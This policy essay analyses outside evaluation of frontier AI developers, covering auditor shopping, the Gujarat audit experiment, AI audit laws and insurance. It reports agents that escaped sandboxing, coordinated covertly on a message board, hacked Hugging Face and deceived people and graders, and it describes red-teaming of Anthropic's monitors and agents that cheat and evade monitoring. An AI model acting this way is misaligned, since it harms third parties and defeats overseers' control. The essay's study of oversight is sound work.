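Shopping for an evaluator also makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is safe. If there are 100 safe models, which always pass, and 100 unsafe ones, then 120 models pass under random assignment, and one in six of those is unsafe. With shopping, 167 pass, and two in five of those are unsafe.

The calculation depends on the evaluators making different mistakes. If all five used the same test with the same blind spot, they would all pass or all fail the model, and trying more of them would not help Larkfield. Variety among evaluators is one of the main reasons to use outsiders, but it also makes shopping for a favorable evaluation more likely to work.

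A duty to publish every result would stop Larkfield from discarding four bad reports, but not from hiring an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. Suppose four of the five evaluators fail unsafe models 90% of the time and the other only 40% of the time. The average is still 80%, so a randomly assigned evaluator still passes Larkfield's model 20% of the time. If Larkfield knows which one is lenient, it can hire that one and pass 60% of the time, with no discarded reports to find. Preventing this requires taking the choice away from Larkfield or penalizing the evaluator for leniency.

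### The Gujarat audit experiment

Economists have tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the air and waste water. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

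Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They placed about half of the plants, picked at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
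- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

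The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants to compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for particulates (soot and dust) just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings for particulates just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
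| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and re-checks, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | About 0.09 too low |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

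Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better firms joining the experiment. The difference also suggests that many auditors already knew how to report accurately.

Plants also polluted less once auditors reported truthfully. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The fall was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a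 small violation but did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants had reason to expect punishment.

The experiment shows the effects of the whole package but not of each part, because every plant under the new rules got the same combination. We can't tell whether assigning auditors at random would have worked if the plants had still paid them, or whether re-checks would have been enough with auditors that the plants chose. Weaker evidence suggests that pay for accuracy and re-checks each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants outside the reform that had recently been re-checked. Neither comparison was randomized, so something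 else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If pay rose without re-checks, auditors could simply keep the extra money, and re-checks alone would still leave them with a reason to please the next client. They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

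Much of this design would suit an audit of whether a developer keeps its promises. If Larkfield promises two weeks of biological testing in its framework, a second auditor can read the same records and count the days. The design is less suited to testing a model's abilities, because results can depend on the tester's skill. Two laboratories measuring the same waste water should get nearly the same answer, but two competent teams testing Larkfield's model might honestly find 14 successful volunteers and 18, because one was better at elicitation. Paying the first team for agreeing with the second would then reward similar results rather than accurate ones, since the second team might be the less skilful one.

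### Credit ratings and future business

Even well-known evaluators may favor the companies that pay them. Frontier developers could object that their evaluators have reputations to protect, unlike a small firm measuring waste water for a few hundred dollars, but credit-rating agencies are well known too. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate them, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. In 2011 Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by Standard & Poor's, which the issuers paid, and Egan-Jones, which investors paid. According to the summary by Duflo and colleagues, the two agencies' ratings differed more where Standard & Poor's plausibly had more business at stake.

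Both agencies rated the same companies, so differences between good and bad borrowers cannot explain the gap. The gap also grows with the value of the client, which is hard to explain by a difference in the agencies' methods. The study supports the Gujarat result, but it is weaker evidence because it is observational.

The finding matters for AI because it concerns future business, which most of the new rules don't address. Suppose Larkfield pays an auditor a flat $2 million a year, whatever the auditor finds, and the auditor hopes to keep the job for another five years. The auditor could still lose $10 million in future fees if it displeases Larkfield.

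### Laws and bills on outside evaluation

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a version from before the bill became law, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

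California chose to certify evaluators without requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result, and the company must not control the IVO's conclusions. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

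SB 813 leaves plenty of room for opinion shopping. Larkfield has a reason to want a favourable audit, since one could help it in court, and the law does not require it to publish an unfavourable one. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and funding, but it does not have to list the clients it failed.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, goes further. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would require a yearly compliance audit of any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO. The audit would check whether a company follows its own framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough.

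*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the IVO to report at least every six months and to send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. If Larkfield hired five IVOs in turn, officials would have every report, including unfavorable ones. The lead assessor would have to certify that the IVO had no conflict of interest, as later regulations would define it. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report each year on how independent the IVOs are from the AI industry. But the developer would still hire the IVO, so it could choose a lenient one from the licensed list.

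Anthropic has circulated its own bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and alert it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment that found an imminent risk of the most serious kinds. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

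The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to choose and appoint qualified independent evaluators for their models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer is exempt from this outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

| Rule or proposal | Who chooses and pays | Status in December 2026 |
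|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The law registers auditors and does not assign them | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Enacted in spring 2026 |
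| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Published July 2025; voluntary to sign |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developer, from licensed IVOs for the largest companies | Introduced 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees; not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer may pay; who chooses has not been reported | Private draft; not law |

Federal law might override Illinois's audit duty before the first audits in 2028. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists SB 315 among the state laws the bill is meant to displace. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to committee. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state rules on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Illinois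 dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

None of these measures has a public body assign the evaluator or pay it from a common pool, so they resemble Gujarat's old system more than its reform. Illinois, California and the two federal proposals all forbid making an evaluator's pay depend on its findings. This removes the crudest incentive to favor the developer, but the evaluator may still hope to have its contract renewed. The FRONTIER Act improves on the old system by sending the IVO's findings directly to officials and having the federal government license the IVO, but Gujarat's regulator also received every audit report and could withdraw an auditor's certificate.

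CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's proposed federal audit requirement in September. OpenAI's support makes a law more likely to pass, but it is weaker evidence that the law would be strict, since OpenAI would choose its own auditor.

### Mandatory insurance as an alternative

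*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, opposes the model behind the FRONTIER Act and SB 813. In that model, a government sets the safety outcomes it wants, and licensed private organisations compete to certify that companies meet them. The law professor Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Its supporters expect competition to improve the quality of the standards. The essay argues that because the developer is the customer, a certifier may win business by being lenient. It treats SB 813 as a failed bill, but California's governor signed a version without the liability shield that the essay describes.

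The essay instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance. The developer would still pick the insurer and pay it, but the insurer would lose its own money by being too lenient. Suppose an insurer covers Larkfield for up to $1 billion, and the true chance of a disaster that large is 3% a year. On average the insurer will pay out $30 million a year. If it accepts Larkfield's claim that the chance is only 1%, it may charge little more than $10 million and lose about $20 million a year on average. A certifier that accepts the same claim loses nothing unless somebody proves the claim wrong.

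This is an advantage for losses that an insurer can afford. But if the disaster would cost $100 billion, the policy gives the insurer a stake in only 1% of the harm, and it has no financial reason to investigate the rest. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. The backstop would make cover easier to buy, but it would also weaken insurers' incentive to investigate, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance needs robust liability law, since an insurer has a financial stake in harm only to the extent that somebody can make its client pay for it.

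Insurance alone would also do little to improve disclosure. An insurer needs to know about Larkfield's 14 volunteers to set a premium, but it has no reason to tell the public. If a law made the premium public, outsiders might infer from a high one that something was wrong, but they wouldn't know what.

### The case for licensed verifiers

Supporters of IVOs answer that the government would control which verifiers may compete. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the FRONTIER Act draws on specialists' expertise and greater capacity while leaving the Commerce Department to set the licensing criteria. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, says the bill holds developers and verifiers accountable to one public standard. A verifier that passed unsafe models to please a client could then lose its licence and, with it, all its clients.

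Whether that threat works depends on how many clients the verifier has and how likely it is to get caught. Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay $5 million a year. If it fails Larkfield's model, Larkfield leaves and the verifier loses $5 million. If it passes the model, it keeps Larkfield but risks losing its licence and the full $20 million. Passing the model is more profitable whenever the chance of losing the licence is below one in four. With two clients, that threshold rises to one in two, and with one client, passing the model is always more profitable unless the verifier is certain to lose its licence. The FRONTIER Act's IVO duty would cover only the largest developers, so most verifiers would have few such clients.

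Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, but this made little difference while nobody checked their readings. So the supporters' reply is convincing only if the licensing authority regularly repeats some of the verifiers' work. In the same example, if the regulator re-examined half of all assessments and always recognised a bad one, the chance of losing the licence would rise to 50%, and a verifier with four clients would do better to be strict.

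Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls the choice between a single IVO and a competitive market an open question, and says that a market fits voluntary certification more naturally than mandatory checks for catastrophic risk. That concedes a good deal to critics who worry that developers will shop for lenient evaluators, because a lenient certificate would do the most damage when the risk is catastrophic.

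### Too few evaluators

The shortage of qualified evaluators is a better argument for letting developers choose their own than any argument about competition. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Far fewer can do any particular job, since a team good at finding hidden aims in a model may know nothing about virology. By contrast, Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms to assign, all certified to do the same measurements. If only two organisations could evaluate Larkfield's biology test and one of them employed Larkfield's former head of safety, there would be little point in choosing between them at random.

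Strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool of qualified people further. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. A rule against ever having worked at a frontier developer could exclude many of the best people, whereas a rule against current shareholdings would exclude few if evaluators helped new staff sell their shares.

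The shortage of specialists affects the alternatives too. An insurer would need the same specialists to estimate the chance of a disaster, and a regulator would need them to re-check a verifier's work. The shortage doesn't justify letting the developer pay the evaluator, because a common fund could pay instead, even if the developer chose the evaluator or only one was qualified.

Koivula and Tlaie propose such a fund. Each frontier developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the evaluators. At 2025 spending levels, each of the top companies would have contributed about $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500. A nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would rotate between companies. This is the closest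 AI proposal to Gujarat's central pool, but companies would join voluntarily, so a developer unhappy with its evaluator could stop contributing unless the levy were made compulsory.

Philanthropists now supply much of the money, and Koivula and Tlaie consider this support unpredictable and too small. METR's share of a grant through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, was about $17 million in 2024. A single large developer could owe more than that every year under the proposed levy.

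Rotation also has a drawback, because each new auditor has to learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign an auditor for several years where this takes a long time. Longer assignments would suit a frontier developer, whose tools and training methods might take a new team months to understand. An evaluator that Larkfield could not dismiss for three years would have time to learn the company and could criticise it without losing the contract.

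Even with more money and a better selection process, evaluators would still be short of time if developers set the timetable. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five working days before its release but received only four. Such work often needs at least 20, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that changing this would take a law that requires outside evaluation and specifies how extensive it must be.

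## What outside evaluations have added to developers' own reports

Outside evaluators are scarce and expensive, and developers already publish a good deal about their own models. Comparing an outsider's report with the developer's report on the same facts can show what readers gain from the outsider. An outsider who checked Larkfield's system card might discover the January lapse, which would be new to readers. She might accept the 98% refusal rate but argue that it is weak evidence about the danger, which would change how readers interpret it. She might also agree with the card, or miss the lapse because nobody showed her the January logs.

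Few published pairs of developer and outside reports cover the same facts closely enough to compare. The best pair covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible.

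The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another, and they ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. Agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. They reached the internet through the same service, found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, and broke into the company between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found they had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

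Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. OpenAI's 37-page technical report and the outside evaluators' 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), both came out on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two.

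| Subject | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's report | What the outsiders added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | No count | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack | New information |
| Motive | Finding solutions to the test | Learning how the test's automated scorer worked | A different interpretation |
| Models involved | Mainly the internal model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% and 5% of the agents | Agreement, with figures |
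| Deceiving people | Little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers | Some misleading descriptions aimed at Hugging Face; few other clear cases | Broad agreement, with examples |
| Warning signs from May to early July | Several, which staff did not act on or did not fully understand | Outside the agreed questions | Nothing |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster | Outside the agreed dates | Nothing |

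### Scale and motive

The clearest addition is the number of agents. OpenAI described a "collective", which could have meant only a few. The investigators found that the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face.

They also described how the agents organised themselves. One agent, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. A company that monitored each agent separately could easily miss a plan divided among hundreds of them.

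The two reports differ most on motive. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and it described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal those solutions. Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how they would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. They had no need to steal flags, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

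*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account that OpenAI published the same day, is closer to this view. It calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag and that in many cases their beliefs about the grader kept them working on the attack.

Some agents probably were looking for answers. OpenAI describes one that broke into an application on another company's platform on 9 July to look for a solution that an earlier agent might have left there. But METR's explanation is better supported for the attack as a whole, because it accounts for why agents that already had the flag carried on. The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right, since keeping the answers off the internet might stop an agent from copying them but would not stop one from trying to deceive its examiner.

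OpenAI reported little evidence that agents had tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. The investigators' searches mostly supported this, but they found agents that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions. They also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human about what was happening and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

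### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and their report would have been much weaker without those visits. In total, they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models during the investigation at about $400,000.

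On the first visit, the outside evaluators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI then gave them about 200 more. To find out how much they were missing, they later took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

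For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for use of the message board. The investigators repeated their test and this time found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and believed they had identified the agent behind six more. They estimated that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

This method could help any outsider who suspects that a company has shown them only a selection. The outsider needs one nearly complete record to check the selection against. An auditor at Larkfield could draw 100 jobs at random from the company's computing bills and ask for the test results that each job produced. If Larkfield had left the volunteer test out of the file, the auditor would have a fair chance of noticing.

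The extra visits also changed the findings, since the about 285 transcripts from the first two visits could not have shown 700 attackers. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the public would have had a less reliable account of how many agents took part and how they worked together.

### Using one of the models to investigate the attack

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The three investigators could not read them in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest.

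One of the agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' outputs were often missing key details, wrong or overconfident.

The analysis agents also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

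These problems affect some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents matches the text search, which needed no judgement. The count of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of which agents had joined in. Conclusions about motive are less certain still, because they depend on a model's interpretation of what other models wrote about their reasons.

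Mother Jones fairly remarks that the result is "not exactly a complete study", as the investigators themselves acknowledged. They also said they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. With more time, people could have read more of the transcripts, but probably never most of them.

Several questions also remained open because the investigators could not query the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them directly. They did not know why so many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They also could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records, although they thought this was unlikely to have materially changed the message board data.

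OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though the private version had more than 100. It also cut some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the report.

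The investigators also admitted in a footnote that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced their judgement while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stood by their findings, but the tone is probably somewhat gentler than it would have been if OpenAI had been required to let them in.

### Questions outside the investigators' scope

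Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew the facts that reflect worst on OpenAI's management from the company's own technical report. In late May, one team noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody had taken over the software service with administrator powers. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

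According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although other staff had identified it on 27 June. The information seems not to have reached the people who needed it. An outsider could have asked why, and the answer would be relevant to California's later allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, all about the models and their behaviour, the instructions they received and the design of the test. The scope did not include how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how good its own investigation was.

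OpenAI reported that during one training run, its models had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators could publish the basic facts sooner by doing a narrower investigation, which is roughly what OpenAI allowed.

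OpenAI might have been less candid without outsiders. It knew that METR and Redwood were about to publish. According to Forlini, Hugging Face had also released its own technical account on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. A company in that position gains little by leaving out facts that others may already have. The comparison cannot show how much this influenced OpenAI, because nobody knows what it would have written otherwise.

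Outsiders did not check OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also said that the instructions and software it uses for customers can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include confirming its claims. OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was closer to a second-party evaluator because it was retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

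Forlini also noticed that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt the agents had received. One of the seven questions for the outsiders was about the agents' instructions, so an inquiry with a narrow scope can still cover something the developer leaves out.

### METR's tests at Anthropic and across four companies

David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor and restrict AI agents inside Anthropic. 4o4-ai reports that Anthropic had described many of these systems in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available to answer his questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. METR said that none of them severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report.

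80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* apparently describes the same exercise. The tester had to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to start a "rogue deployment" (an AI system running inside the company without permission) and avoid getting caught. This is a much harder test of a safety claim than reading the documents. It can reveal a weakness that the developer's staff did not know about and so could not have disclosed. But three weeks of work on some of the systems can't show that the rest are sound.

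The exercise was part of METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to SuanNi's summary of the 320-page report in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, AI agents could secretly start limited rogue deployments, but these would not hold up under a thorough investigation. The agents also often cheated to raise their scores and could exploit gaps in monitoring. No developer could have made this comparison alone, because its rivals would be unlikely to give it the raw reasoning of their best internal models.

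The July incident fits both parts of that conclusion. Agents cheated on hard tasks and took advantage of weak monitoring, and OpenAI connected them to the attack within about a day of the alert on 19 July. But the reassuring part depends on somebody investigating thoroughly, and OpenAI's staff looked into the agents' activity on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

Even a recently published periodic assessment can also miss an important development. METR's report came out on 19 May but covered February and March, so it could not have included the first message on the agents' board at OpenAI, which dates from 12 May.

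METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement changed how readers might interpret the evidence but gave them no new fact to check, because Anthropic could withhold that evidence. SecureBio's retest of OpenAI's o3 on virology was easier to evaluate because SecureBio published scores that separated o3 from o1.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

While the Hugging Face investigation was under way, METR and Redwood were running a separate pilot of embedded evaluation at OpenAI. It lasted from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

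Outside evaluators found flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

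The pilot gave OpenAI new information. The company said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards while it expanded the monitoring system. What the public learned is less clear, because readers cannot tell how much of the internal report the summary left out or whether the omitted parts were more serious.

OpenAI also told the evaluators that it had repaired every vulnerability affecting its products' safeguards. The announcement included this assurance alongside the evaluators' own finding, although they had not verified the repairs. Britain's AISI had a similar problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Repeating the original tests in a follow-up visit would probably take much less time than the first evaluation.

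OpenAI claimed in its August report that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack early. The pilot had ended 15 days before the report came out, but its findings were still private. They don't contradict the claim, because the evaluators examined the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. But they would have helped readers decide how far to trust OpenAI's judgement of its own monitors.

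### Why the published cases may not be typical

In most of these cases, the developer chose its evaluators, what they could see and which questions they would answer. A company that expects a bad result can refuse to be evaluated. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report agreed to take part, so the report contains little information about those that did not, such as xAI.

Suppose developers publish 100 safety reports, and 40 of them contain a serious error. The developers let outsiders check 50 of the 60 sound reports but only 10 of the 40 flawed ones, and the outsiders catch half of the errors in the reports they check. They will publish findings of serious errors in five of the 60 reports checked, or about 8%, when the true rate across all the reports is 40%.

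The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Outside evaluations sometimes happen because something has gone badly wrong, as it had at OpenAI in July. If most published cases began with an accident, they will make developers' reports look worse than they usually are. Both biases probably exist, and there is no good estimate of which is larger.

A developer may also learn of outside evaluators' findings before it finishes its own report. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood's assessment would inform its technical report. The investigators submitted their first draft on 1 August and several more before publication. When the two reports agree, OpenAI may have reached the same conclusion independently or learned it from the drafts. Some of the investigators' findings may therefore appear in OpenAI's report as its own, which would make the outside evaluation look less useful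 than it was.

An outside evaluation can lead a developer to find problems before the evaluators start work. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its hacking incidents while it was preparing records for METR. A comparison of the two final reports would not show that METR contributed to this discovery.

An outsider's agreement with the developer is the hardest result to interpret. Suppose again that 40% of reports contain a serious error. If an outsider would notice such an error only 20% of the time, her agreement lowers the chance that the report is wrong from 40% to about 35%. If she would notice it 80% of the time, her agreement lowers it to about 12%. Both outsiders would report that they agreed, so a reader would need to know about their access and methods to tell the stronger check from the weaker one.

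An outside evaluation that agrees with a developer's report can also rest partly on the developer's word. In 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5 and found it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. Asking such questions is sensible, and a false answer could later embarrass the company. But if OpenAI had been wrong about its own model, METR could have repeated the mistake while appearing to confirm the result.

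### How to test the value of outside evaluation

For a fairer test, a regulator could choose developers' reports at random, including reports on models that caused no trouble, and send outsiders to examine the companies that wrote them. Gujarat's regulator did something similar when it re-checked a random share of auditors' readings. Participation would have to be mandatory, because the developers with the most to hide would be the most likely to decline.

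The developer would deposit its finished report before hearing any of the outside evaluators' conclusions, and the evaluators would finish their own report before reading the developer's. Urgent dangers would have to be an exception. If the evaluators found a hole in the developer's defences, they should tell the developer at once and record the date, so that readers could still see who found it.

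The developer and the outside evaluator should also agree in advance which claims the evaluator will test, as in Apollo Research's later assessment at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists that assessment's four claims, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. With a fixed list, readers can see which claims the evaluator confirmed, rejected or could not assess. People who did not know which report came from the developer could then judge whether the differences between the two reports mattered.

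The test would also have to estimate how many faults outsiders miss. One method is to send two teams that do not talk to each other. Suppose the first team finds ten faults at Larkfield and the second finds eight, including four that the first team also found. The second team has then found 40% of the first team's faults. If it is equally good at finding other faults, its eight are 40% of the total, which would be about 20. The teams have found 14 different faults between them, so about six remain undiscovered.

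That estimate is probably too low. Some faults are easy for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. The estimate also leaves out anything Larkfield hid from both teams. Two teams with the same list of approved interviewees might agree closely and both miss the January lapse.

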